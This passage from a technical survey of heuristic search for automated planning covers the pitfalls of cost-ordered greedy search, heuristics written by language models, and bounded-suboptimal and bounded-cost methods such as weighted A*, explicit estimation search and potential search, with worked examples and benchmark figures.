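Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati (2011) argue in *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful* that this is a general weakness of searching on cost. They divide a search into discovery, which finds a plan, and proof, which shows that it is the best. Suppose the two best plans for a task have 10 and 1,000 actions, and either could be cheaper. Finding the shorter plan takes time at most exponential in 10, but proving which is cheaper takes time exponential in 1,000, because a general planner has to find the longer plan to compare them. A satisficing planner needs only discovery, but if it orders its open list by cost, it may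 do much of the work of the proof before it finds any plan.

Their simplest example is a counter that wraps around, like a ring road. The road has 1,048,576 stops, with the depot at stop 0 and the customer two stops back. Every leg costs 1 except the first leg backwards, a toll bridge that costs 524,288. The two-step route over the bridge costs 524,289 and the long way round costs 1,048,574, so the bridge route is optimal. A search ordered by cost, with no useful heuristic, first visits more than half a million stops in the other direction, because each costs less to reach than the far side of the bridge. A search ordered by number of steps finds the customer almost immediately.

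The waste is greater when the planner can choose among several low-cost actions. For example, getting passengers on and off an aircraft costs much less than flying it. If one flight costs as much as 20 boarding or unloading actions, and the planner has two such actions to choose from at each step, then 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences of these actions cost as much as one flight. Many of these sequences lead to the same state, and a planner that recognizes repeated states can skip the duplicates. But with many passengers, the number of different states is also very large.

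Wilt and Ruml showed why even a good heuristic often doesn't prevent this. If every action can be reversed and the heuristic is consistent, h can change by no more than the cost of the action taken. Suppose h is too low by e at some state, and b actions of cost δ are available there and in all the states below. Each action raises g by δ and h by at most δ, so f rises by at most 2δ per step. A* then has to go at least e/(2δ) steps deep before f rises enough to offset the error, and it adds at least b^(e/(2δ)) states to its list unless it meets repeated states or dead ends. With e = 30, δ = 1 and b = 2, that is 2¹⁵, or 32,768 states. A single expensive action that the heuristic misjudges can cause an error this large, but when the search counts steps, one action can add no more than 2 to the error.

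They tested this on a 15-puzzle position in which tiles 14 and 15 must swap places, and changed only the cost of a move.

| Cost of moving tile n | Highest cost divided by lowest | States expanded by greedy search | States expanded by A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 881 | 76,599 |
| n | 15 | 36,932 | 482,948 |
| n² | 225 | 1,156,044 | 3,575,939, without finding a plan |

One of the two tiles has to move out of the other's way first. If tile 14 moves, h rises by 1, 14 or 196, depending on the cost function, and greedy search expands all the states with a lower h before it continues from there.

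The remedy is to order the list by an estimate of the number of steps left. Wilt and Ruml set the cost of moving tile n to n³ and ran several searches on the 100 standard positions. Greedy search on cost failed on at least one position. Weighted A*, which multiplies h by a factor before adding it to g, also failed on at least one with every factor they tried from 1 to 1,000. The search on steps solved all 100 in a hundredth of a second on average, though its plans cost more than eight times as much as the best that other methods found. Cushing and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the planner estimates the number of steps on the lowest-cost path to the goal, so that cost still influences the search.

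A wide range of costs does not always prevent greedy search on cost from solving a task. Wilt and Ruml also tested routes on a large grid where the cost of a step depends on the row. Costs vary widely across the grid, but neighboring steps cost nearly the same, and the search repeatedly reaches states it has already seen. Greedy search on cost solved all of these tasks, though it needed 68,778 expansions, compared with 18,642 for the search on steps.

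The average size of local minima does not reliably predict where greedy search will fail. Wilt and Ruml (2012), in _When does Weighted A* Fail?_, measured it on a smaller sliding puzzle with 11 tiles. They defined a local minimum as a connected group of states that the search can leave only through a state with a higher h. The average size was 2.48 states when every move cost 1 and 2.47 when moving tile n cost 1/n, yet greedy search did well in the first case and badly in the second. Local minima can lie inside larger ones, so a search that escapes from one may still be trapped.

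The correlation between h and the true number of steps to the goal was a better predictor. It was 0.71 in the puzzle with equal costs and 0.37 in the other. Across the domains studied, greedy search was fast when this correlation was strong or when h was extremely accurate. Otherwise, it could expand more states than A*, as it did in one of the road networks, where short streets within cities connect to long roads between them. Straight-line distance in that network had a correlation of only 0.02 with the number of roads left to take.

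### Recent work on memory and node selection

Greedy search stores every state it generates, so it can run out of memory as A* does. In *GONDOR to the Rescue*, Vernik, Tuisov and Shleyfman (2026) found that greedy search often used up 8 GB within 30 to 200 seconds. Their algorithm, GONDOR, marks about 1% of states at random as outposts. When memory is full, it deletes everything else and continues from the outposts. Once it reaches the goal, it has kept only some of the states along the way, so it runs short searches to fill the gaps between them.

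In tests on planning tasks with numeric quantities, the best version of GONDOR stored the states already seen in a Bloom filter, a very compact record that occasionally mistakes a new state for an old one. With the best heuristic for each domain and 8 GB of memory, this version solved 308 of 400 tasks, against 302 for ordinary greedy search, a small gain on an ordinary computer. The gain was larger with the 512 MB of a small device, where it solved 298 against 285. GONDOR usually takes longer to fail, because it keeps searching after ordinary greedy search has run out of memory.

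Asai's planner chooses the next state with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The open states are the leaves of a tree, and each selection starts at the root. At every branch, the planner weighs the average h of the states below against how widely their values vary, since a branch with varied values may still contain a very good state. This spreads the search more sensibly than always taking the lowest h, but each selection has to descend from the root to a leaf, which is slow when plans are thousands of steps long. Asai therefore follows a descent of d steps with d expansions of ordinary best-first search from the leaf it reaches, which keeps the descent time per expanded state constant.

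He combined this with novelty and LAMA's four lists in a planner called Nεbula. In 5 minutes, Nεbula solved an average of 192.2 of the competition tasks, compared with 177 for LAMA's first search. In 30 minutes, it solved 230.6, compared with 204. The tree search accounts for much of the gain in the short runs, since a similar planner without it solved only 172 tasks in 5 minutes. In 30 minutes, that planner solved 226, which was 4.6 fewer than Nεbula, whose tree was using up its memory by then.

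### Heuristics written by language models

FF and landmark counting work in any domain, but a heuristic written for one domain can use that domain's structure. Experts used to write such heuristics by hand. Corrêa and colleagues had language models write them. Their prompt contained a description of the domain, two sample tasks, example heuristics for two other domains and some of the planner's code. They requested 25 Python heuristics for each domain, ran them all on training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most. They then used it in greedy best-first search on much larger tasks. In block stacking, the training tasks had at most 29 blocks, while the larger tasks had up to 488.

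| Heuristic | Planner's language | Tasks solved, of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| FF | Python | 243 |
| FF | C++ | 295 |
| Best heuristic from conventional machine learning | C++ | 371 |
| Written by the language model DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

Language models often produce invalid plans when they plan by themselves. Here the planner builds the plan from the real actions, and the model's program affects only the order in which the planner searches. The improvement over FF in the same planner was uneven. Three of the eight domains account for 112 of the 130 additional tasks, and in Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles, the new heuristic solved 4 tasks while FF solved 10. The comparison also favors the language model in one respect, since FF needs no training tasks or preparation for a new domain.

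A year later, Pereira and colleagues asked a model for heuristics that make search unnecessary. Every state that hill climbing can reach should have a successor with a lower h, so that the planner never gets stuck. A program checks each heuristic on the training tasks. When it finds a state without such a successor, it sends that state and the h-values back to the model, which writes a new version. In the example of swapping two blocks, the revised heuristic added 2 at the start because each block was in the other's way. The estimate then began at 6 and fell to 5 with the first move.

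With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model, hill climbing with these heuristics solved an average of 623.3 of 900 tasks, with a limit of 5 minutes per task. The 2025 method with the same model and greedy best-first search solved 573, and FF with greedy search solved 298. The new method needed an average of 3.4 attempts per domain instead of 25. When the researchers told the model only which tasks it had failed to solve, without feedback about particular states, hill climbing with the resulting heuristics solved 412.3 tasks.

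The heuristics were checked only on small training tasks, so hill climbing could still get stuck on a larger one. This happened once in 2,700 test runs. All the other failures were due to the time limit, and some domains remained hard. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, the new heuristics solved 30 of 90 tasks, only one more than FF.

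## The case for a guaranteed factor of the optimum

When a satisficing planner returns a plan of cost 12, its user cannot tell whether the best plan costs 11 or 2. An optimal planner finds the best plan, but only if it finishes. Bounded-suboptimal search is a compromise in which the user chooses a factor w of at least 1, and the planner returns a plan that provably costs at most w times the optimal cost C*.

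The planner can guarantee this with only a lower bound on C*. Suppose the courier's planner has a plan of cost 12 and has shown that no plan costs less than 8. The plan then costs at most 12/8 = 1.5 times the optimum. An optimal planner has to raise the lower bound until it equals the cost of the plan. With w = 1.5, the planner can stop when the bound reaches two thirds of that cost, so it may avoid expanding the many states above that level.

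A factor also suits tasks of very different sizes. A company that plans thousands of delivery routes can ask for every plan to be within 10% of the optimum. A single cost limit would be too generous for the short routes and impossible to meet for the long ones.

### Weighted A*

Ira Pohl introduced the best-known method, weighted A*, in 1970. It differs from A* only in ordering the open list by g + w·h instead of g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is the estimated cost of reaching the goal. With w = 1 it is ordinary A*. As w grows, the search gives more preference to states that seem close to the goal and comes to resemble greedy best-first search.

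For the courier's task with stops X, Y and Z, the priorities after the planner has expanded S are as follows.

| w | X: 9 + w·1 | Y: 4 + w·3 | Z: 2 + w·6 | Expanded after S | Cost of the plan | Limit, w × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 8 | Y, then Z | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 14 | Y | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 20 | X | 12 | 24 |

With w = 2, for example, the planner expands Y and finds a path of cost 10 to G. Since h(G) is 0, this path has priority 10, ahead of X and Z, so the planner returns it.

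The proof of the bound starts from the same observation as the proof for A*. Until the planner returns a plan, the open list always contains a state s that lies on an optimal plan and has the correct g-value, g(s) = g*(s). Suppose the planner takes a goal state off the list with a path of cost C.

- Since h is 0 at the goal, the goal's priority is C. The planner took it off no later than s, so C ≤ g*(s) + w·h(s).
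- Since w is at least 1, g*(s) + w·h(s) ≤ w·(g*(s) + h(s)).
- Since h never overestimates, g*(s) + h(s) ≤ C*.

Together these give C ≤ w·C*. For the courier with w = 3, the state s is Z, and the chain is 12 ≤ 20 ≤ 24.

### Cheaper paths to states already expanded

Unlike A*, weighted A* may have to expand a state twice even when h is consistent, because w·h may be inconsistent. With w = 3, the weighted estimate is 15 at S and 3 at X, so it drops by 12 over a drive that costs only 9. The planner can therefore expand a state and later find a cheaper path to it. Expanding the state again corrects the paths it built on the old one, but in some domains this takes a lot of time.

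Chen and Sturtevant (2021), in *Avoiding Re-expansions in Suboptimal Best-First Search*, note that the literature has not always been clear about whether weighted A* should re-expand states. If h is consistent, the planner can skip re-expansions and still keep the bound, because g(n) is at most w·g*(n) whenever it first expands a state n.

To see why, suppose this holds for every state expanded so far, and the planner now takes n off the list. Let m be the first state on a cheapest path to n that the planner has not yet expanded. The state before m on that path satisfies the claim, so g(m) ≤ w·g*(m) as well. Since n came off the list no later than m,

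g(n) + w·h(n) ≤ g(m) + w·h(m) ≤ w·(g*(m) + h(m)).

Because the heuristic is consistent, h(m) is at most h(n) plus the cost of getting from m to n. The right-hand side is therefore at most w·(g*(n) + h(n)), and subtracting w·h(n) from both sides leaves g(n) ≤ w·g*(n). When n is a goal state, this is the bound on the plan's cost. The argument fails if the heuristic is inconsistent, and the planner then has to re-expand states to guarantee the bound.

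Skipping repeat expansions can make search much faster. Thayer and Ruml (2008), in *Faster Than Weighted A\**, tested it on grids of 2,000 by 1,200 cells where moves are free in the top row and cost one more in each row below. On these grids, weighted A* without repeat expansions beat every other method they tried, except at the largest factors. But the shortcut is not safe to combine with every other speed-up. Jump point search, for example, saves time on grids by skipping paths that are equivalent to ones it already considers. Carlson, Harabor and Stuckey, in *Avoiding Node Re-Expansions Can Break Symmetry Breaking*, showed that weighted A* without repeat expansions, combined with techniques of this kind, can fail to reach the goal even when a path exists.

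### A rule for choosing states

Weighted A* is only one way to stay within the bound. The state s in the proof has f(s) ≤ C*, so fmin, the lowest f on the open list, is also at most C*. This holds for any expansion order, as long as the planner follows up cheaper paths to known states. Ruml derives from this the general rule that a planner may expand any state with f ≤ w·fmin. If that state is a goal, its f is the cost of the plan, which is therefore at most w·fmin ≤ w·C*.

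In the courier's task with w = 1.25, both weighted A* and a planner that uses the rule can expand S and then Y, which reveals the plan of cost 10. Z is still on the list with f = 8, so fmin is 8 and the limit is 1.25 × 8 = 10. The rule therefore lets the planner return the plan immediately. Weighted A* gives Z priority 2 + 1.25 × 6 = 9.5, ahead of the goal's 10, so it expands Z first and returns the plan of cost 8. That plan is better, but the user didn't require the improvement, and on a large task the extra expansions could take hours.

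Thomas, Wissow and colleagues point out in *Bounded-Suboptimal Beam Search* that a planner that relies on fmin may lose the bound if it ignores lower-cost paths to known states. An ignored path could be the one that keeps fmin below C*.

Judea Pearl and Jin Kim published **focal search**, the first method of this kind, in 1982. The planner keeps a second list, the focal list, which contains only the open states with f ≤ w·fmin and can be ordered by any criterion. Pearl and Kim ordered it by d, the estimated number of steps to the goal, so that the planner would reach a goal in as few expansions as possible.

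This often works badly. As the search approaches a goal, d falls but f tends to rise, because an admissible h usually underestimates the remaining cost. The states with the lowest d are therefore often close to the cost limit, and their successors exceed it. *Finding Acceptable Solutions Faster Using Inadmissible Information* (Thayer and Ruml, 2010) describes how the focal list keeps emptying and refilling as a result.

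**Optimistic search** (Thayer and Ruml, 2008) looks for a plan first and proves the bound afterwards. It runs weighted A* with a weight higher than w; Thayer and Ruml used 2(w − 1) + 1. Once it has a plan, it expands the states with the lowest f until the plan's cost is at most w·fmin.

For the courier with w = 1.2, the higher weight is 1.4. The priorities are 10.4 for X, 8.2 for Y and 10.4 for Z, so the search finds the plan of cost 10 through Y. This plan exceeds the limit of 1.2 × 8 = 9.6, so the planner expands Z, the state with the lowest f, and finds the plan of cost 8. With w = 1.25, the first plan would have been good enough.

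In tests on temporal planning, where the planner minimizes total duration, optimistic search behaved much like weighted A* with a higher weight but kept the tighter guarantee. At small factors, it often halved the search time. If the first plan is outside the bound, however, some of the time spent finding it is wasted.

The rule needs an admissible h to compute fmin, but the planner can choose among the permitted states with any estimate, even one that may be too high. In *Fast and Loose in Bounded Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, Thayer, Ruml and Bitton computed a better estimate during the search. If h were exact, f at a state would equal the lowest f among its successors. For the courier, f is 5 at S and 7 at Y, its best successor, so the error over that step is 2. Adding 2 for each remaining step changes the estimates at X, Y and Z from 1, 3 and 6 to 3, 5 and 8. The true costs are 3, 6 and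 6, so the corrected estimate is exact at X, closer at Y and too high at Z.

Thayer and colleagues ordered the open list by g plus the corrected estimate, capped at w·f. The cap preserves the bound by the same argument as for weighted A*, and it is looser than g + w·h because w multiplies g as well as h. On grids where every move cost the same, the method beat weighted A* at factors below about 1.25 and tended to lose at higher ones. In temporal planning, it was sometimes far faster than weighted A* and sometimes far slower.

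**Explicit estimation search.** Thayer and Ruml presented this method in their 2010 report and at a conference in 2011. It uses the admissible h for the proof, and the corrected cost estimate and an estimate of the steps remaining for guidance. Call g plus the corrected estimate the expected cost of a state. At each step the planner chooses like this:

- It looks at the states whose expected cost is within a factor w of the lowest expected cost, and picks the one with the fewest steps left. If its expected cost is at most w·fmin, the planner expands it.
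- Otherwise it considers the state with the lowest expected cost, on the same condition.
- If that also fails, it expands the state with the lowest f, in the hope of raising fmin.

The corrected estimate is never lower than h, so any state that passes the test also has f ≤ w·fmin. So the planner works on the proof whenever the lack of one prevents it from pursuing a promising state.

**Dynamic potential search.** Gilon, Felner and Stern's method of 2016 expands the state with the highest value of

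(w·fmin − g) / h.

The numerator is the cost the planner can still add without exceeding the limit, and the denominator is the estimated remaining cost. For the courier with w = 1.25, fmin is 7 after the first expansion and the limit is 8.75. Y has 4.75 left before the limit and an estimate of 3, a ratio of 1.58, so the true cost from Y could be 58% higher than the estimate and the plan would still be within the limit. The ratio for Z is 6.75/6, or 1.13, and X is already over the limit, so the planner expands Y.

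If the errors in h grow in proportion to h, ranking states by this ratio is the same as ranking them by their probability of leading to an acceptable plan. The ratio does not account for the time needed to find that plan. The ratios also change whenever fmin does, so the planner groups states with the same g and h and reorders the groups.

Chen and Sturtevant worked out which priority functions of g and h keep the bound w without repeat expansions. One of them orders states by g + h while g is less than h, and by (g + (2w − 1)·h)/w after that. The planner starts as A* and then switches to a weight of 2w − 1, which is higher than w. The solution still stays within the bound because the early part of the search uses a weight of only 1.

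For the courier with w = 2, the priorities are 6 for X, 6.5 for Y and 8 for Z. The planner goes through X and returns the plan of cost 12, which is within the limit of 16, whereas weighted A* returned the plan of cost 10. Avoiding repeat expansions with this function requires a stricter form of consistency. On a graph whose edges run both ways, the h-values of two states may differ by no more than the distance between them.

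*New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search* (Fickert, Gu and Ruml, 2022) introduced **RR-d**, which replaces the careful choice in explicit estimation search with simple alternation between three queues, as LAMA does with its lists. One queue is ordered by expected cost and leads towards low-cost plans. Another is ordered by steps remaining and leads towards plans that are quick to find. Both contain only states with f ≤ w·fmin. The third contains every open state, ordered by f, and is there to raise fmin.

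### How the methods compare

Fickert and colleagues compared these methods on 1,652 tasks in 48 domains from the optimal tracks of past planning competitions. Every planner used the LM-cut heuristic and had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The results for w = 1.5 were:

| Method | Tasks solved | Average expansions | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted A* | 995 | 569 | 0.65 |
| Explicit estimation search | 967 | 558 | 0.91 |
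| Dynamic potential search | 1,012 | 472 | 0.55 |
| RR-d | 1,025 | 383 | 0.65 |
| RR-DXES | 1,052 | 371 | 0.65 |

The averages are geometric means over tasks that all the planners solved. RR-DXES, which solved the most tasks, is a variant of RR-d that divides the number of steps remaining by the estimated probability that the plan will be within the bound. At w = 4, however, RR-d solved more tasks than RR-DXES.

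Half a century of work has thus produced a fairly small gain on planning tasks. RR-d solved 3% more tasks than weighted A*, and RR-DXES solved 6% more. Explicit estimation search solved fewer than weighted A*. It had done best overall in Thayer and Ruml's 2010 tests, but those used puzzles and pathfinding instead of competition tasks. On the planning tasks, it expanded about as many states as weighted A* but took 40% longer, which suggests that the extra estimates and queues took more time than they saved.

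The best method also varied with the domain. In the ball-carrying domain Gripper, weighted A* and dynamic potential search each solved 20 tasks, while RR-d solved 9. In Elevators, RR-d solved 28 tasks and the other two solved 23 each. RR-d was the fastest overall on sliding tiles, pancake sorting, robot vacuuming and racetracks, with the clearest lead at small factors.

One planner in the comparison used the same measure of expected effort as RR-DXES but had no separate queue for raising fmin. It solved only 894 tasks, because fmin rose too slowly and few states qualified for expansion. A version of explicit estimation search that expanded the lowest-f state only when nothing else qualified also did poorly. A bounded-suboptimal planner has to find a plan and raise the lower bound, and it is hard to predict which goal the next expansion should serve. Alternating between them worked better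 than any of the more elaborate rules that Fickert and colleagues tried.

All of these planners are forms of best-first search. In 2026, Thomas and colleagues adapted beam search, which searches one depth level at a time and keeps only a fixed number of states at each level. Ordinary beam search is fast but can discard every state that leads to a goal. The new version admits a state to the beam only if f ≤ w·fmin, and keeps every unexpanded state on an open list. When the beam has no candidates left, a new one starts from the state with the lowest f, so the planner eventually finds a plan if there is one. It clearly outperformed the earlier methods on the 15-puzzle, but Thomas and colleagues tested no other domain and call the comparison preliminary.

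### Plans better than the bound requires

Weighted A\* usually returns a plan much closer to the optimum than its guaranteed factor requires. In *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019) ran it on 568 competition tasks with six heuristics and factors from 1.2 to 16. With five of the heuristics, the median plan was optimal at every factor. With the sixth, the median rose to only 1.1 times the optimum. Three quarters of the plans were below 1.15 times the optimum, or below 1.3 times with the weakest heuristic.

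Holte and colleagues suggest the square root of w as a rough guide to the ratio of a plan's cost to the optimum. In one set of 568 plans with w = 4, only 8 cost more than twice the optimum, and with w = 16 none cost more than four times the optimum. These tasks may be easier than average, because the comparison included only tasks that had a known optimum and that every combination of factor and heuristic could solve. On sliding tiles, pancake sorting and vehicle routing, the median plan was suboptimal at w = 2 and above, but the worst plans were better than the worst from the competition tasks.

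The proof of the bound shows why it is loose. For the courier with w = 3, the chain was 12 ≤ 20 ≤ 24. The gap between 12 and 20 arises because the planner took the goal off the list well before it would have reached Z. The gap between 20 and 24 comes from multiplying g(Z) = 2 by 3, a step that only simplifies the algebra. In most tasks, errors in h add a third gap, but here h(Z) is exact.

After the search, the planner can therefore give the user a tighter guarantee. Let F be the highest priority of any state the planner took off the list, and let gmin be the lowest g on the list at that moment. Holte and colleagues proved that

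C/C* ≤ w·C / (F + (w − 1)·gmin).

The courier's planner with w = 3 removed S from the list at priority 15, when gmin was 0, so the plan costs at most 3 × 12/15 = 2.4 times the optimum. If h is consistent, dividing C by fmin always gives a bound at least as tight. Here fmin, the lowest f on the list at the end, is 7, at Y, so the bound is 12/7, or about 1.71, while the true ratio is 1.5. On the competition tasks with w of at least 2, the formula with F gave the exact ratio at least a quarter of the time for every heuristic but one, and computing it took almost no extra time.

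A planner that finds a better plan than the bound requires may have spent time that the user would rather have saved. Before weighted A* returns a plan of cost C, it expands every state it reaches with g + w·h < C. Thayer and Ruml point out in their 2010 report that expanding only those with w·(g + h) < C would be enough to prove the bound for the same plan. There are fewer of these, because w multiplies g as well. In the example with w = 1.25, weighted A* expanded Z, which the proof did not require.

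Some users want a reasonable plan quickly and ignore the guarantee. Wissow, Yu and Ruml (2024) designed Speed* for them in *Tunable Suboptimal Heuristic Search*. Speed* orders states by g + h plus a penalty for each step remaining, and stops as soon as it generates a goal. A single parameter sets the size of the penalty. Speed* often found a better combination of plan cost and search time than either weighted A* or RR-d. Wissow and colleagues conclude that enforcing a bound makes search less effective, with no benefit to these users.

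### When a larger factor slows the search

Increasing w does not always make weighted A* faster. Wilt and Ruml tested it in 2012 with weights from 1.1 to 20, alongside A* and greedy search. In many domains, it expanded fewer nodes as the weight rose. In others, a small weight helped, but larger ones made the search slower again.

TopSpin is a puzzle with a ring of disks and a turnstile that turns several neighboring disks at once. Larger weights sped up the search when the turnstile held three disks but slowed it down when it held four, and with four, greedy search expanded more states than A*. The correlation between h and the number of steps to the goal was 0.59 with three disks and 0.28 with four, which fits the pattern Wilt and Ruml found for greedy search.

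A large weight does harm by reducing the effect of g. In A*, each step into an unpromising region raises g, so the planner soon turns to states elsewhere. With w = 20, the planner expands a state before another whose h is 1 higher, even if the first state's g is 19 higher. If many states have a low h but are far from the goal, the planner may expand nearly all of them before turning elsewhere.

An accurate heuristic can prevent this. In one of Wilt and Ruml's road networks, h correlated strongly with the true remaining cost (0.95) but hardly at all with the number of steps left (0.09). Greedy search expanded about as many states there as weighted A* did with its best weight.

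The same problem occurs in planning. Thayer and colleagues found that, on temporal tasks, weighted A* often improved as the weight rose and then got worse as it rose further. Optimistic search got worse sooner in one of these domains, because it uses a higher weight than the user's factor.

However, the planner doesn't have to use the user's factor as its weight. A plan within a factor of 2 of the optimum is also within a factor of 20, so a planner given a limit of 20 can search with a weight of 2 and still keep the guarantee. But the best weight differs between domains, and the planner doesn't know it in advance. Explicit estimation search avoids part of this problem because, as w grows, it becomes a search on the estimated number of steps instead of cost.

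## The case for a fixed cost budget

Some users know the most a plan may cost before the planner starts, such as a van driver with fuel for 300 kilometers or a traveler with $500 left. A plan within 10% of the optimum is no use to them if the optimum is over the limit, and if the optimum is far below the limit, they can accept a plan that costs far more than 10% above it. Stern, Puzis and Felner (2011), in *Potential Search*, defined bounded-cost search as the problem of finding a plan of cost at most a given constant C as fast as possible. Their example is a travel website whose customer has to arrive before a meeting. The cost is the arrival time, and any itinerary that gets the customer there on time is acceptable.

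Planners with other aims can find a plan within a cost budget C, but they do unnecessary work. An optimal planner keeps searching after it has found a plan within the budget. A planner that finds one plan and then improves it may first find several that exceed the budget. A bounded-suboptimal planner needs a suboptimality factor, and the user cannot work out the right one, C/C*, without knowing the optimal cost C*.

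Even when weighted A*'s weight is the exact ratio of the budget to the optimal cost, C*, it is a poor substitute for giving the search the budget itself. On 75 positions of the 15-puzzle, Stern and colleagues set the budget at 1.5 times C* and the weight at 1.5. Weighted A* expanded 124,619 states on average, while their method, potential search, expanded 18,394. The extra search produced better plans than the budget required. With a weight of 3, weighted A* expanded only 24,060 states, but a user who doesn't know C* has no basis for choosing that weight.

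### The budget as an aspiration level

*Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017) illustrates Simon's idea with a car buyer who lists some requirements, including a price below $10,000, and buys the first car on the lot that meets them all. This buyer can judge each car on its own, whereas a buyer who wanted a price within 10% of the lowest would need to know something about the rest of the lot. Similarly, a planner with a budget only has to add up a plan's cost and compare it with C.

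The budget C is only partly like Simon's aspiration level, because his aspiration level rises and falls with experience, while C stays the same throughout the search. If no plan fits within C, the planner reports this, and the user decides whether to raise the budget.

A fixed budget also makes the planner simpler, because it still has to find a plan but no longer has to raise fmin. Researchers are still looking for better ways to balance those two tasks. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026), for example, makes the choice between them partly random. With a fixed C and an admissible h, the planner can discard any state with f above C, since no plan along that path can fit the budget.

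A cost limit is a constraint, but general constraint solvers are poorly suited to planning within one. In *Faster Bounded-Cost Search Using Inadmissible Estimates*, Thayer, Stern and colleagues (2012) point out that such solvers need all the decision variables in advance, when the number of actions in the plan is still unknown.

### Potential search

After discarding the states that are over budget, the planner must choose among the rest. Suppose the budget C is 120, and the open list contains state a, with g = 100 and h = 3, and state b, with g = 10 and h = 90. A* would expand b, because its f is 100 and a's is 103. But at a, the planner has 20 left in the budget and an estimated 3 still to go, while at b it has 110 left and an estimated 90 to go. State a is therefore more likely to lead to a plan within the budget, even if b might lead to one with a lower cost.

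Potential search expands the state with the lowest value of

h / (C − g),

which is the ratio from dynamic potential search turned upside down, with the fixed budget C in place of the changing limit w·fmin. Here it is 0.15 for a and 0.82 for b.

Stern and colleagues define the potential of a state as the probability that it lies on a plan of cost at most C. They assume that the true remaining cost is h multiplied by a random factor r, and that r has the same distribution at every state. A plan through the state then fits the budget if g + r·h ≤ C, which means r ≤ (C − g)/h. This becomes more likely as (C − g)/h increases, whatever the distribution of r. The state with the lowest h/(C − g) therefore has the highest potential, so the planner can find it without calculating any probabilities.

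This ordering depends on the assumption that the error in h is proportional to h. If the error were instead a random amount added to h, a plan would fit the budget when that amount was at most C − g − h. The state with the lowest f would then have the highest potential, so potential search would expand states in the same order as A*. Proportional errors are plausible for straight-line distance on a map, because a longer line is likely to meet more obstacles. For the 15-puzzle, Stern and colleagues solved 50 positions optimally and compared h with the true cost at 2,507 states along the solutions. The best-fitting line was 1.34h − 2.47, which is close to proportional.

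These are the values of h/(C − g) for the courier's task with stops X, Y and Z after the planner has expanded S.

| Budget C | X | Y | Z | States expanded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Discarded | 1 | Discarded | S, Y | No plan exists |
| 8 | Discarded | 0.75 | 1 | S, Y, Z | Plan of cost 8 |
| 9 | Discarded | 0.6 | 0.86 | S, Y, Z | Plan of cost 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | S, Y | Plan of cost 10 |
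| 12 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.6 | S, X | Plan of cost 12 |

With C = 10, the planner expands Y, finds the plan of cost 10 and returns it. With C = 9, it finds the same plan but rejects it, then expands Z and returns the plan of cost 8. With C = 7, it discards X and Z, whose f-values are 10 and 8. It still has to expand Y, whose f-value is 7, but rejects the plan it finds there because it costs 10. The open list is now empty, which proves that no plan costs 7 or less.

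In another test on the 15-puzzle, Stern and colleagues gave all 75 positions the same budget. With a budget of 55 moves, potential search expanded 23% as many states as A* needed to find an optimal plan. With 65 moves it expanded 4%, and with 90 moves 1%. Optimistic search with a weight of 1.5 expanded only 13% at 55 moves, but never less than 6% at any budget. Each weight they tried worked well only for some budgets, whereas potential search has no weight to set. Its advantage was much smaller on a second problem, choosing 20 nodes in a network that together lie on as many shortest paths as possible, where it took about as long as a simple depth-first search that cuts off branches that cannot succeed.

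### Bounded-cost explicit estimation search

Potential search expands the state most likely to lead to an acceptable plan, but the user wants that plan quickly. In an example from Thayer and colleagues, it expands a state with a potential of 0.90 that is ten actions from the goal before a state with a potential of 0.89 that is one action away.

Potential search can take the route with more actions even when h is exact. Suppose one route to the goal has two actions of cost 10 and another has seven actions of cost 1. With a budget of C = 20, both are acceptable. After the first action, h/(C − g) is 10/10 = 1 on the short route and 6/19 ≈ 0.32 on the long one, so potential search follows the long route. It does the same with any larger budget.

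Thayer and colleagues therefore adapted explicit estimation search to a fixed budget, keeping its expected cost (g plus the corrected estimate). The planner discards states with f above C and chooses among the rest like this:

- If any state has an expected cost of at most C, it expands the one with the fewest estimated steps to the goal.
- Otherwise, it expands the state with the lowest f.

The second rule is for budgets that are probably too low. If no state seems likely to lead to an acceptable plan, the planner may have to prove that none exists. Expanding states in A* order then avoids expanding the same state more than once when h is consistent.

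The courier's corrected estimates of 3, 5 and 8 give expected costs of 12 at X, 9 at Y and 10 at Z. With C = 9, only Y qualifies under the first rule, but the plan through Y actually costs 10. The planner then applies the second rule, expands Z and finds the plan of cost 8.

The new method made little difference when all actions cost the same. On the ordinary 15-puzzle, it expanded about as many states as potential search and was slightly slower, because it computes more estimates. When the cost of moving tile n was 1/n, it was more than 10,000 times faster for many budgets. In a cleaning task where a robot's moves cost more as it picks up more dirt, it was about 100 times faster with large budgets.

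### Expected effort search

The first rule treats a state with an expected cost just below C the same as one far below it, although the first is much more likely to lead to a plan that is over budget. Fickert, Gu and Ruml (2021), in *Bounded-Cost Search Using Estimates of Uncertainty*, combined probability and effort in a single number. Expected effort search expands the state with the lowest value of

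T / p,

where T is the estimated effort to find a plan below that state and p is the probability that the plan will fit the budget. Sean Dobson and Patrik Haslum had proposed this ratio in 2017 for particular planning heuristics.

The reasoning is the same as for Simon and Kadane's treasure hunters, who should dig first where the probability of success per day is highest. Suppose the planner has to choose between states m and n. If it starts with n, it spends T(n), and with probability 1 − p(n) it also has to spend T(m). Starting with n is therefore better if

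T(n) + (1 − p(n))·T(m) < T(m) + (1 − p(m))·T(n).

Cancelling the equal terms leaves p(m)·T(n) < p(n)·T(m), or T(n)/p(n) < T(m)/p(m). In the example from Thayer and colleagues, with the number of actions as T, the ratio is 1/0.89 = 1.1 for the nearer state and 10/0.90 = 11.1 for the farther one, so the nearer state comes first.

This argument assumes that the planner searches below one state at a time, gives up after spending T there, and learns nothing from the failure about its chances elsewhere. A real best-first search switches between parts of the graph, so the formula is only a guide.

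Fickert and colleagues use the estimated number of steps to the goal as T. To compute p, they model the possible plan costs with a bell curve centered on the expected cost, with a standard deviation of half the gap between the expected cost and f. If h is admissible, they cut the curve off below f, since no plan through the state can cost less. The probability p is the share of the remaining area that lies at or below C.

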